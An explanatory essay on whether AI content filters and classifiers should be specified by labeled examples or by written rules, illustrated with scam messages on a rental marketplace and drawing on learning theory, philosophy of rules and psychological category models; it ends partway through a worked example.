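# Specifying Unwanted Behavior by Example Instead of by Rule

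## What it means to specify unwanted behavior by example

Specifying unwanted behavior by example means giving an AI system a few concrete cases, each marked acceptable or unacceptable, and letting it generalize from them to new cases. The usual alternative is to write a general rule. Designers choose between the two when deciding which requests a chatbot should refuse, which posts a social network should remove, or what a filter should block. A filter is a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system.

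A specification is whatever the designer supplies to indicate which behavior is unwanted. It may consist of rules, exemplars, or both. A rule is a general statement, in words or in code, of the conditions under which the system should flag a case. An exemplar is a single labeled case. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, call the two methods instruction-driven and example-driven, and compare them to civil law, which rests on codified rules, and common law, which draws on earlier rulings. The comparison somewhat overstates what an exemplar provides, which is usually only a label. A common-law judge also gives reasons for the ruling, and later courts work from those reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) puts that practice at the center of its own parallel between legal precedent and training data.

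### A rental marketplace

Suppose a website lists homes for rent and takes payment through its own checkout. Some people who post listings try to get tenants to pay elsewhere, either to avoid the site's fee or to disappear with the deposit. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Rental scams hit home with $65 million in reported losses* (2025) counts nearly 65,000 reports of rental scams of all kinds between January 2020 and June 2025, with a median reported loss of $1,000. The site's operators therefore want to flag messages that try to get tenants to pay outside the site.

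A short rule might be "flag any message that asks a tenant to pay outside the platform's checkout." A short set of examples might look like this.

| | Message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Wire me the deposit tonight and I'll take 10% off the rent." | Flag |
| 2 | "The booking page is down, so my agent will email you a payment link." | Flag |
| 3 | "Please pay the deposit through the booking page by Friday." | Allow |
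| 4 | "Pool heating is optional. If you want it, give the caretaker $20 in cash." | Allow |

The rule classifies the first three messages correctly and the fourth incorrectly. Message 4 asks for payment outside the checkout, but the sender isn't trying to lure anyone. Airbnb's *Pricing and payment transparency* addresses this case by requiring bookings and mandatory fees to go through the platform while letting hosts collect an optional fee offline, such as one for pool heating, if the guest agrees. Flagging message 4 would be a false positive, which is an acceptable case that the system flags or refuses. A system with many false positives over-refuses.

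The rule can also allow messages it should block. "Text me before you book and I'll explain how my other tenants do it" gets through because it doesn't request payment, and the sender asks for it later by phone. An unwanted case that the system allows is called a miss, or false negative. The designer can repair the rule. Airbnb's version forbids six practices, including asking to communicate off the platform before booking, and makes an exception for certain hosts who manage their listings through connected software. Such repairs work, but they tend to come after somebody has met the case that needed them.

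The four exemplars don't make clear how to classify the message "The cleaner takes $60 in cash when you check out." It resembles message 4, since the tenant hands a modest sum of cash to someone on the premises, but it also resembles message 1, since the tenant apparently cannot decline to pay. Airbnb's written policy does settle the question, at least for most hosts, because mandatory fees must go through the platform. A designer who had this distinction in mind could add a fifth exemplar to convey it, but if the designer had never thought about it, the classification would depend on how the system happened to generalize from the first four.

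A system's boundary is the line between the cases it flags and those it allows. Many classifiers draw this line indirectly, by computing a score for each message, say from 0 to 1, and flagging the message if its score reaches a threshold the designer has chosen. If the cleaner's message scores 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 flags it and a threshold of 0.8 lets it pass. Lowering the threshold catches more lures but also stops more honest hosts, so the choice depends on how the designer weighs one error against the other. Neither the rule nor the four exemplars specify that weighting. Both errors have practical consequences. According to Vrbo's *About off-platform booking*, the rental site automatically blocks host messages that contain contact details before a booking, offer another way to book, suggest another way to pay, or direct the traveler to make contact elsewhere. Vrbo may suspend a listing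 after repeated violations. It also publishes a telephone number for hosts who think they have received a "false warning".

### Why start from cases

People can often recognize things they cannot define. An experienced fraud investigator may spot a scam message from its urgency or an overly convenient excuse, without being able to say how much urgency is too much. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) argue more generally that the criteria behind social decisions differ from group to group and may be difficult or even impossible to formalize; online communities routinely enforce unwritten norms. OpenAI publishes a long written account of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, but acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that tone and style are hard to convey in prose, and uses examples to show them.

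New abuses also tend to appear as individual incidents before anyone can describe them in general terms. *When Rules Fall Short* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) describes this problem at TikTok, where staff collect suspicious videos, assess the harm and then write or amend a policy. This often takes several months, but imitations of a new video can flood the platform within days. One example was a sticker reading "#teamwork", used to coax viewers into giving likes or follows. It was effectively clickbait, but the written definition of that kind of clickbait did not include the word. Another was AI-generated video of food in human form, often showing somebody eating it, which fitted no existing definition.

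A platform can respond to an incident using examples of it, without first writing a rule. In Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)*, a customer defines an incident with a few examples and the service starts detecting similar content. The marketplace could do the same with the first three complaints about a new trick, but it would still need those complaints. Yu and colleagues note that a platform typically has few or no labeled samples of a problem it has not yet defined, so examples shorten the delay in responding without removing it.

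The other common argument concerns lists of banned words. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* documents a current filter from Amazon's cloud division that blocks exact matches. A marketplace that uses such a filter to ban "wire transfer" will miss "w1re transfer" and "send it straight to my account", and it will block a tenant who writes "I never pay by wire transfer". Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) write in *Policy-as-Prompt* that minor alterations easily defeat such first-generation tools. This is a good argument against word lists but a rather weak one against rules in general, because a word list is a very crude kind of rule. The one-sentence rule above covers "w1re transfer" as long as the moderator or language model applying it goes by the message's meaning and not its spelling.

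Exemplars can also be evaded. Seamus Nally, chief executive of the rental platform TurboTenant, told Real Estate News (2026) that some fraudsters now recruit freelancers in the United States to create fake listings, without telling them the work is fraudulent, because a listing posted from abroad immediately raises suspicion. This tactic gets around a location check, and a collection of labeled messages would not stop it, since the wording need not change.

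### What a written rule offers

One reason to write things down, according to OpenAI, is that people can "read, inspect, and debate" a text and point to it when a model's behavior surprises them. A published rule also makes changes visible, because someone has to edit it. If the marketplace blocks a host's message under a rule, it can name the sentence the host violated, and the host can comply or argue that the sentence does not apply. If the specification consists of four labeled messages, the marketplace can only tell the host that the blocked message was too much like two of them.

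Writing a rule also exposes disagreement among the designers. Two members of staff may agree on all four labels in the table but think message 4 is harmless for different reasons, one because the fee is optional and the other because $20 is a trivial sum. They will not discover this until they have to label the cleaner's $60. If they had tried to write the rule first, they would probably have had to settle the matter. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model that labels content according to a policy supplied to it, describes this as a benefit of its policy format. Each policy needs a definition, inclusions, exclusions and borderline examples, so policy writers must state criteria that they might otherwise have assumed everyone shared. OpenAI reports that people can often reach consensus on model behavior once they write down the tradeoffs precisely.

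Rules and examples also differ in how they handle new cases. If someone launches a new payment app next year, the marketplace's rule already covers a request to use it, but the exemplars cover it only if the system treats the app as relevantly like a bank transfer. A rule can still misjudge a case it covers. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of the character it wants its model Claude to have, says that clear rules offer transparency and predictability, make violations easier to identify and make the model harder to manipulate. It also says that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and can produce poor outcomes when followed rigidly where they do not serve their goal. Anthropic is comparing rules with good judgment there, not with examples, but message 4 is the sort of failure it describes. OpenAI has addressed the same gap with more general text. *An updated Model Spec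 for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the Model Spec around five values, partly so that models can exercise judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address.

Most designers can use both rules and examples. OpenAI attaches a fairly small number of examples to its written principles, usually a compliant and a non-compliant response to a hard, borderline request. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), who previously led safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook, advise policy writers to give examples both of what a category includes and of neighboring content it excludes.

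Not all commercial tools let customers follow that advice. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* describes a filter that takes a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. The samples show only what the filter should block, and AWS tells customers not to write exceptions into the definition. The marketplace could describe messages 1 and 2 well enough in this format, but it would have no obvious place for the pool heating.

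### Where the examples act

A set of exemplars can enter a system at three different points, and the same four messages will behave differently at each.

The system may keep the exemplars and compare new messages with them. It uses embeddings to compare texts by meaning rather than spelling. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a trained model computes from a text. The numbers work like coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a map, and a longer list fixes a point in a space with more dimensions, where texts that the model treats as similar lie close together. "Wire me the deposit tonight" and "Send the bond by bank transfer before midnight" share only the word "the", yet their embeddings should be close. The marketplace computes and stores an embedding for each exemplar once. When a new message arrives, the system computes its embedding, measures the distance to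 the stored ones, and flags the message if it is close enough to a bad one. Microsoft's *Custom categories* describes its rapid service in roughly these terms, as embedding search with a lightweight classifier. Chen and Zhang use distance more cautiously, to retrieve past cases that may be relevant, and a person or a language model then decides whether each one applies.

A designer can also put exemplars in a language model's prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few labeled examples, here the four messages with their labels, followed by the new message without one, and the model supplies the missing label. The model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, do not change, so the examples affect only the answer to that prompt. Palla and colleagues call this technique in-context learning, its other common name,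 and show a prompt that combines a written policy with examples of violating and acceptable content. Four examples may be quite effective because the model has already learned what a deposit is and how advance-payment frauds usually work. However, the designer cannot easily tell how much the model's answer depends on the examples and how much on what it had learned before.

When exemplars are used as training data, they change the model's weights. The system labels each training message, compares its answer with the correct label, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Training generally takes more than a few examples. Microsoft's standard service requires at least 50 positive samples and accepts up to 10,000 samples in all. It uses a language model to generate more, and training can take several hours. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers go further and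 are trained on examples generated from a written list of harmful and harmless categories. Palla and colleagues note that in large labeled datasets, individual annotators' mistakes tend to average out. However, large datasets make it harder to change the policy. A designer can quickly remove a stored exemplar from an index or delete a line from a prompt, but a trained classifier retains the effect of its old labels until someone retrains it, and Palla and colleagues observe that relabeling the existing data is often impractical.

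## What a few examples leave undecided

Suppose the rental marketplace describes every message by four yes-or-no features: whether it asks for payment outside the checkout, whether the payment is compulsory, whether the sum is large, and whether the message mentions a deposit. These features give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of message. A complete classification labels each kind either "flag" or "allow", so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible classifications. If the designer labels six kinds, each of the other ten could still get either label, which leaves 2^10, or 1,024, classifications that agree with all six labels.

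For any one of the ten unlabeled kinds, exactly 512 of those classifications flag it and 512 allow it, because they come in pairs that differ only in their label for that kind. Both members of each pair agree with the six exemplars. A majority vote among these classifications would therefore tie on every unlabeled kind, and adding exemplars would not break the tie for the kinds still unlabeled. Even with 15 of the 16 kinds labeled, two classifications remain, and they disagree about the last one.

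A system that generalizes at all must therefore favor some of the surviving classifications over others. The examples cannot justify that preference, because all the survivors fit them equally well. It has to come from somewhere else, such as the choice of features, a measure of similarity, or what a language model learned before it saw the examples. The count therefore shows that the reliability of a generalization depends on assumptions that the examples do not contain. It does not show that generalizing from a few cases is hopeless, because it gives equal weight to thousands of classifications that no reasonable marketplace operator would want.

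### Grue, quus and a hat in church

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar conclusion in the mid-twentieth century using a word he invented, "grue". Given some future date, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. No emerald has to change color to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which predict different colors for the emeralds that miners dig up after the date.

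Goodman argued that whether a property seems artificial depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Grue seems artificial to people who grew up with "green" and "blue" because its definition in those terms includes a date. But let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", green is the artificial property, since it amounts to grue before the date and bleen after it. Goodman thought people favor "green" because it has a long record of use in successful predictions, which is a fact about the history of language rather than about emeralds. The same problem arises in the marketplace. If all its labels date from 2026, they cannot rule out the policy "flag requests for outside payment until the end of 2026 and allow them afterward". A system avoids that policy only because the date is not among its features or because it treats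 the date as irrelevant.

Goodman's puzzle is about what to predict, and Saul Kripke raised a related one about what a person means in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and must now work out 68 + 57. The answer should be 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done so far fits both functions. Kripke observes, in a passage Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that he never gave himself the answer to this sum in advance and had given himself "only a finite number of examples".

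If the rule is stated in words, the skeptic can ask the same question about the words. If adding means counting two heaps together, perhaps "counting" meant something odd for heaps of more than 57. Kripke's response, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes as a skeptical solution, is roughly to stop looking for a private fact about what the person meant and to look at whether other speakers accept the answer.

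Few designers will worry about quus, but the puzzle draws attention to the counting argument's assumption that the right classification already exists for the system to find. A designer who never considered the cleaner's $60 may have had no view on it.

The legal philosopher Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, gives an everyday example. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat when entering a church. Another takes off his own hat at the door and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand, moved slowly, put the hat under the seat, or left it off until the end of the service. Hart notes that the boy can have these doubts even about points that are clear to his father. The demonstration also doesn't show whether the boy's mother should take off her hat, which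 the words "every man and boy" make fairly clear.

In practice, boys work out what the example means. According to Hart, they rely on common sense, knowledge of the purposes adults think important, and a feeling for what kind of occasion a church service is. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing starts with some of this knowledge, but a simple classifier with four features has only whatever went into choosing those features.

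### Rules are open at the edges too

Written rules also leave some cases undecided. Hart's example is a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, airplanes and roller skates. Deciding whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor means deciding how much quiet in the park to give up for children who enjoy such toys, which the people who wrote the rule probably never considered. Hart argues that better drafting would not eliminate all such cases, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it arises.

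When that happens, in Hart's view, the rule works much as an example does. An official has to compare the toy with a plain case, such as a car, and decide whether it is similar enough in the respects that matter. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, finds significant similarities between this account and the psychological theory of prototypes, which also explains categories by their central members. Scholars disagree somewhat about how much of Hart's argument concerns language. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* treats it mainly as a policy argument that officials ought to apply rules in a way that leaves them some discretion.

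This makes the two methods equal only in borderline cases. Hart adds that a rule's wording limits which features demand attention "both more permanently and more closely than precedent does". Under a rule against vehicles in the park, someone with a bicycle knows the argument will be about whether a bicycle is a vehicle. If the gate displayed only a photograph of a car with a line through it, the argument could just as well be about noise, size, engines or parking, and the ban might cover a man with a loud radio.

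The marketplace's features give a rough measure of the difference. The rule "flag any message that asks for a compulsory payment outside the checkout" determines how to classify all 16 kinds of message, though a moderator may not be sure whether a "voluntary" cleaning fee that every tenant pays is really compulsory. The four labeled messages from the marketplace's table have the same vagueness, because somebody must decide which features a new message has. They also leave the other 12 kinds unlabeled, so there are 2^12, or 4,096, ways to classify them.

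Hart also gives some guidance on when a general rule works better. The law can forbid killing outright because few circumstances change how people judge it, and the exceptions, such as self-defense, are easy to state. It cannot list in advance everything that reasonable care requires, because the precautions worth taking vary too much between situations, so courts apply a broad standard and decide case by case what it requires. By that test, a request to wire the deposit suits a rule, since hardly anything could make it acceptable, while the small local fees that hosts collect in person are better handled through examples.

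### Assuming a form for the boundary

A system can narrow the candidates by assuming that the boundary has a particular form. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the term "version space" for the set of all candidates of that form that agree with the labels so far. A program can start with every candidate and remove those that each new label contradicts.

Suppose the marketplace assumes that the boundary is a conjunction, meaning a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "outside the checkout and compulsory". A conjunction can require each of the four features, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3^4, or 81, conjunctions in place of 65,536 classifications. The marketplace's four messages and the cleaner's have these features:

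| Message | Outside checkout | Compulsory | Large sum | Mentions deposit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wire me the deposit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flag |
| 2. My agent will email a payment link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Flag |
| 3. Pay the deposit through the booking page | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| 4. Optional pool heating, $20 in cash | Yes | No | No | No | Allow |
| The cleaner takes $60 in cash | Yes | Yes | No | No | None yet |

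Messages 1 and 2 rule out any conjunction that depends on whether a deposit is mentioned, because only one of them mentions it. They also rule out any that requires one of the other three features to be absent. Message 3 shows that the payment must be outside the checkout, and message 4 shows that this alone is not enough. Three conjunctions survive: "outside and compulsory", "outside and large", and "outside, compulsory and large". They give the same result for 8 of the 12 unlabeled kinds of message and different results for the other 4. One of those 4 is the cleaner's message, which "outside and compulsory" flags and the other two allow.

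Without the assumption, the survivors tied on all 12. The labels have not changed, so the whole improvement comes from the assumption, and the agreement is only as trustworthy as that assumption. All three conjunctions wrongly allow the "Text me before you book" message because it does not ask for a payment outside the checkout.

Further labels sometimes expose a bad assumption. If the designer wants to flag outside payments that are compulsory or large, and flags a small compulsory payment and a large optional one, no conjunction fits the labels and the version space is empty. A system can avoid this by ranking candidates instead of excluding them. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can represent any of the 65,536 classifications, so none is ruled out in advance. Learning programs usually prefer small trees, but, as with grue, which trees are small depends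 on the questions available to the program.

### How many well-chosen cases are enough

A designer who picks the cases can often settle the boundary with very few. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a class of candidate boundaries as the smallest number of labeled cases that is enough to single out any boundary in the class. The cases must work for every learner whose guesses are consistent with the labels. Otherwise, a teacher and a learner could cheat by agreeing on a code in which the choice of cases identifies the boundary.

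If the marketplace flags the cleaner's message, only "outside and compulsory" remains. Message 2 is then unnecessary, because messages 1, 3 and 4 and the cleaner's are enough to identify the boundary among the 81 conjunctions. Goldman and Kearns prove that identifying a conjunction that uses r of the available features, and ignores at least one, takes r + 2 cases. This boundary uses two features, so no set of three cases could identify it.

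Two examples are enough to specify a threshold if the learner knows to look for one. Suppose the learner knows that the site flags cash requests at or above some whole-dollar amount between $1 and $1,000. A designer who wants the threshold at $50 can show a $49 request marked "allow" and a $50 request marked "flag", which together rule out every other threshold. A learner that had to find the threshold by asking about one amount at a time, halving the range with each question, might need ten questions. If the learner didn't know the rule was a threshold, the designer's two examples would give it labels for those two amounts and no information about the other 998.

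Goldman and Kearns extend this to boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit on each of several whole-number quantities. For d quantities, the designer needs two opposite corners of the box as members and one non-member just outside each of its 2d faces, which makes 2 + 2d cases in total. That is six cases for two quantities and 22 for ten. The non-members are near misses, acceptable cases that differ from unwanted ones in a single respect.

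Some boundaries that are simple to state take many examples to teach. Suppose the learner is considering 17 candidates: "flag everything" and, for each of the 16 kinds of message, "flag everything except this kind". To teach "flag everything", the designer must show all 16 kinds, because each flagged message rules out only one possible exception. In a written rule, the designer could just write "no exceptions". Goldman and Kearns show that no class of 17 candidates can require more than 16 examples. If the learner did not consider "flag everything" a possibility, the designer could teach any of the other candidates with one example, the message that is the exception. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the alternatives the learner considers as well as on the boundary.

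Finding the smallest set of cases can also be hard. Goldman and Kearns prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method always finds the exact answer. The designer can come reasonably close by adding, at each step, the case that eliminates the most remaining rivals. A larger obstacle is that the designer has to know what the rivals are, and nobody can list all the boundaries that a large language model might adopt from four examples.

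### Inferring something from the choice of cases

Learners may also draw conclusions from which cases the designer showed them. Suppose three flagged messages all ask for wire transfers. The unwanted category could be wire transfers, which contains 4 kinds of message, or payments outside the checkout, which contains those 4 and 8 others. Both categories fit the examples. But if the three messages were picked at random from the broader category, it would be something of a coincidence that all three involve wires.

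Bayes's theorem quantifies the coincidence. The learner's confidence in a category after seeing the examples is proportional to its earlier confidence multiplied by the probability of getting those examples if the category is right. Each example had a 1 in 4 chance of being picked if the narrow category is right and a 1 in 12 chance if the broad one is. For three independent picks, the probabilities are (1/4)^3, or 1 in 64, and (1/12)^3, or 1 in 1,728. The examples therefore favor the narrow category by 27 to 1, so a learner that began with no preference is now about 96% confident in it. One example would have favored it by only 3 to 1. Even a learner that had thought the broad category nine times as likely would now prefer the narrow one by 3 to 1.

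The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths call this the size principle. When several categories fit the examples, the smaller ones gain support, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. A designer who keeps adding similar flagged messages can therefore make the learner less willing to flag anything different. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, cite experiments in which children and adults applied a new word more broadly after one example than after three. But Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people did not follow the principle consistently, although they followed it more often when it was explicit that the examples were picked at random from within the category.

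The calculation depends on picking messages at random from within the category, as a moderator does when drawing at random from a file of confirmed scams. Researchers call this strong sampling. In weak sampling, somebody picks messages without regard to the category and labels them afterward, as a moderator does when labeling every hundredth message on the site. The probability of picking those three messages is then the same whichever category is right, so the 27:1 ratio falls to 1:1.

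Designers often do neither. Suppose the marketplace's designer means the broad category but illustrates it with the three most blatant cases, all wire transfers, and would have picked the same three for the narrow category. The examples then give no evidence of which category the designer meant. A learner that assumes the examples were picked at random will still calculate odds of 27 to 1 in favor of the narrow category and allow requests for gift cards.

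Picking examples at the edges of a range can cause the opposite error. Suppose a designer wants to flag sums from $400 to $600 and shows one message at each end. Two random picks from a range are, on average, a third of its length apart. A learner that treats these examples as random picks could therefore reasonably infer a range about $600 wide, and may flag sums that the designer meant to allow.

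A learner that knows a teacher chose its examples should reason differently. Shafto and colleagues describe the situation with two linked formulas, in which h is a category and d is the set of examples:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The teacher tends to pick examples that will make the learner confident in the right category, and the learner applies Bayes's theorem assuming the teacher does this. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors the most helpful examples. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1. The teacher's and learner's formulas depend on each other, so one way to solve them is to start from random picking and apply them in turn until the numbers stop changing.

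Suppose the unwanted category is either wire transfers alone or wire transfers and gift cards, the learner has no initial preference, and the teacher shows one wire transfer. If the teacher picks at random, the learner is 2/3 confident in the narrow category. A helpful teacher with the broad category in mind would usually show a gift card, which would rule out the narrow category, and would show a wire transfer only a quarter of the time. Taking this into account raises the learner's confidence to 4/5. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 6/7, then 8/9, and eventually close to 1. The learner concludes that a teacher who objected to gift cards would have shown one. That is sensible if the teacher had thought of gift cards. But if the teacher never thought of them, as the park's legislators never thought of the toy car, the learner is wrong to treat the omission as deliberate.

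Shafto and colleagues tested the theory on 73 students with a game about rectangles on a screen. Some students taught the position of a rectangle by marking two points inside or outside it. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge. When the students then guessed rectangles from marked points, those who believed that a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the inside points near the corners. Those who had picked the points themselves showed no significant tendency to do so. The two groups saw different points, so the comparison is imperfect. All the students also knew that the answer was a rectangle, and a content filter usually has less information than that about its boundary.

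The marketplace's first few complaints about a new trick fit none of these models. They include only the messages that somebody noticed and bothered to report, so they are not a random sample of the unwanted messages, and nobody chose them to teach anything.

### Learning from unwanted examples alone

Some systems, including AWS's filter for denied topics and some filters that measure distance to stored examples, use only examples of unwanted cases. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about the limits of learning from only one kind of example. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004) explains the theorem's conditions and corrects several misreadings.

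In Gold's setting, a language is any set of finite strings of symbols, so the set of all unwanted messages counts as one. The learner receives a text, which is an endless sequence of strings in which every member of the language appears at least once and no non-member appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is seeing. It identifies the language "in the limit" if, after some finite time, its guess is correct and never changes. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner can do this for every language in the class, on every text for that language. Gold proved that no class is learnable if it contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

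Johnson explains the proof with a chain of growing languages. For the marketplace, suppose each payment method is one string. The smallest language contains only wire transfers, the next adds gift cards, and each later language adds another method, without end. One infinite language contains every method. An adversary shows the learner only wire transfers until the learner settles on the smallest language, then includes gift cards until it settles on the next, and so on. If the learner never settles on the current language, perhaps because it has already guessed "every method", the adversary stays at that stage forever and the learner never identifies that language. If the learner settles each time, it changes its guess forever and never identifies the infinite language. Once a learner has guessed "every method", only an allowed message could contradict it, because every unwanted message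 fits the guess.

Johnson stresses that the theorem covers every possible learner, including those that prefer simple guesses and those that count a string's absence as evidence against it. The size principle therefore does not avoid the theorem. But the theorem does depend on its exact conditions. A learner that also sees labeled non-members can identify every primitive recursive language, which is a very large class. If the class contains only finite languages, a learner can identify them from members alone by always guessing exactly the strings it has seen. There is also a technical exception when the order of the text is primitive recursive and the learner may answer with a program that lists the language instead of one that tests for membership. Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of that exception.

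Dana Angluin later worked out when members alone are enough. Every language in the class must have a finite set of members that no smaller language contained within it also includes. Thresholds satisfy this condition. If the site flags every whole-dollar amount from some figure upward, a learner can guess that the threshold is the smallest flagged amount seen so far. The guess will be right once the threshold amount itself appears.

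The theorem is less of a threat to a working filter than it may seem. Johnson argues that Gold's standard of success has little to do with how children acquire language, since it requires exact success on every text, however strange, and sets no deadline. Someone who runs a filter wants it to reach a low error rate on ordinary messages quickly. A filter can do that and still fail Gold's standard, and one that meets Gold's standard may take ten million messages to do so. The theorem also doesn't apply when the number of possible cases is finite. With only 16 kinds of message, a learner that flagged exactly the kinds it had seen would eventually be right, though it would miss every unwanted kind until an example of it arrived.

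Producing more members of a language is easier than identifying it. For any countable list of infinite candidate languages, there is a learner that sees only members and, after some finite time, outputs only new strings from the correct language. Those strings may cover only a small part of the language. A system could therefore turn a few scam messages into thousands of genuine variants without being able to determine where the category ends.

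## How prototype and exemplar theories sort new cases

Labeled cases alone don't determine how to classify new ones. Psychologists have two main theories of how people generalize from known cases, and both are easy to implement in software. According to prototype theory, people summarize the known members of a category as one typical case and compare new cases with it. According to exemplar theory, they remember individual cases and compare new ones with those. Given the same labeled cases, the two methods can classify a new case in opposite ways.

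### From definitions to typical members

Both theories developed in opposition to the older classical view, which treats a concept as a definition. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) describes such a definition as a set of features that are "singly necessary and jointly sufficient". Every member has each of the features, and anything that has them all is a member. A triangle, for example, is a closed figure with three straight sides. On this view, no triangle is a better example than any other. A rule such as "flag any message that asks for a compulsory payment outside the checkout" defines unwanted messages in the same way.

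In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of everyday categories better examples than others. She asked 200 American college students to rate, from 1 to 7, how good an example of furniture each item on a long list was. Chair and sofa tied for first, lamp came 31st and telephone came 60th. People also confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm it for less typical birds, and when asked for examples, they tend to name typical members first. Rosch drew on Wittgenstein's remark that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family.

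Ratings of this kind are weaker evidence against definitions than they first appear. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 4 as a better example of an even number than 106, although the raters knew the exact definition. Likewise, two moderators could both apply a strict rule and still agree that one scam message is more typical than another. The failure to find satisfactory definitions for most everyday words is stronger evidence against the classical view.

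The prototype model applies Rosch's observation by computing a prototype for each category from its known members. It averages features that vary by degree and takes the most common value for features such as color. It then assigns a new case to the category with the nearest prototype. Prototypical networks, a type of neural classifier, do this with embeddings. The model also accounts for a result that Medin and Schaffer cite from many earlier experiments. After training on several members of a category, people classify its prototype about as quickly and accurately as the training items, even if they have never seen it. They also forget the training items faster than the prototype over the following days.

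In the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, a concept is a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. He proposes that most natural concepts are convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Assigning every point to its nearest prototype, by ordinary straight-line distance, always produces convex regions. A designer can check whether the unwanted messages form such a region. If two messages are unwanted but a message halfway between them on every feature is acceptable, a single prototype will probably classify some messages wrongly.

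### Comparing a new case with every stored one

Medin and Schaffer argued that people might categorize new cases without a summary of the category. In their context model, a new case brings to mind similar stored cases, or exemplars. The probability of assigning the new case to a category is its total similarity to that category's exemplars divided by its total similarity to the exemplars of all categories.

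To compare two cases, the model starts with a similarity of 1 and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1 for each feature on which they differ. If that number is always 0.15, two cases that differ in one feature have a similarity of 0.15, and two that differ in three have a similarity of about 0.003. One close match therefore counts for more than several moderate ones. A new case that differs from one exemplar in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of about 0.153. If it differed from each in two features, the total would be only 0.045, even though there would still be four mismatches.

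Multiplication also lets one difference outweigh any number of resemblances. A mannequin looks like a person in most respects, but nobody classifies it as one. Medin and Schaffer can represent this by giving the difference between living and lifeless things a multiplier close to zero.

In the 1980s the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to features that vary by degree. His version is the generalized context model. For a new message x, it can be written as:

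P(flag x) = S_flag(x) / [S_flag(x) + S_allow(x)]

S_flag(x) = the sum, over all flagged exemplars e, of exp(−c × d(x, e))

d(x, e) = the sum, over all features k, of w_k × |x_k − e_k|

S_allow is the same sum over the allowed exemplars. The distance d is the sum of the two messages' differences on each feature, and the exponential function turns distance into similarity. When c is 1, an exemplar identical to the new message contributes 1 to the sum, one at distance 1 contributes about 0.37, and one at distance 2 about 0.14. Because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, adding distances has the same effect as multiplying similarities in the context model.

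The sensitivity c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. When c is zero, every exemplar counts equally regardless of distance, so the result depends only on how many exemplars each category has. When c is high, only the nearest exemplars matter.

The attention weights w_k determine how much each feature contributes to the distance, and they usually sum to 1. They can decide cases like the message "The cleaner takes $60 in cash when you check out", which the marketplace's four labeled messages left undecided. The model uses the same four yes-or-no features as before, including whether the payment is compulsory and whether the sum is large. With equal weights and c set to 4, it flags the cleaner's message with a probability of 0.55. If compulsoriness gets a weight of 0.7 and each other feature gets 0.1, the probability rises to 0.76. If the size of the sum gets the 0.7 instead,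 the probability falls to 0.13. The exemplars are the same in all three calculations, so a designer who doesn't know a system's weights can't predict how it will classify a message that the labels leave undecided.

### One message, two results

A smaller example shows how the two theories differ. Suppose a moderator rates messages by how openly they mention payment. "Text me before you book and I'll explain how my other tenants do it" scores 1 because it avoids the subject, and "Wire me the deposit tonight" scores 9. The marketplace flags both, but allows two routine messages that mention payment in passing and score 4 and 5. Now a host writes, "Call me about the arrangements before you reserve," which scores 2.

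The flagged messages average 5 and the allowed ones average 4.5. The new message is 3 from the flagged average and 2.5 from the allowed average, so the prototype model classifies it as allowed.

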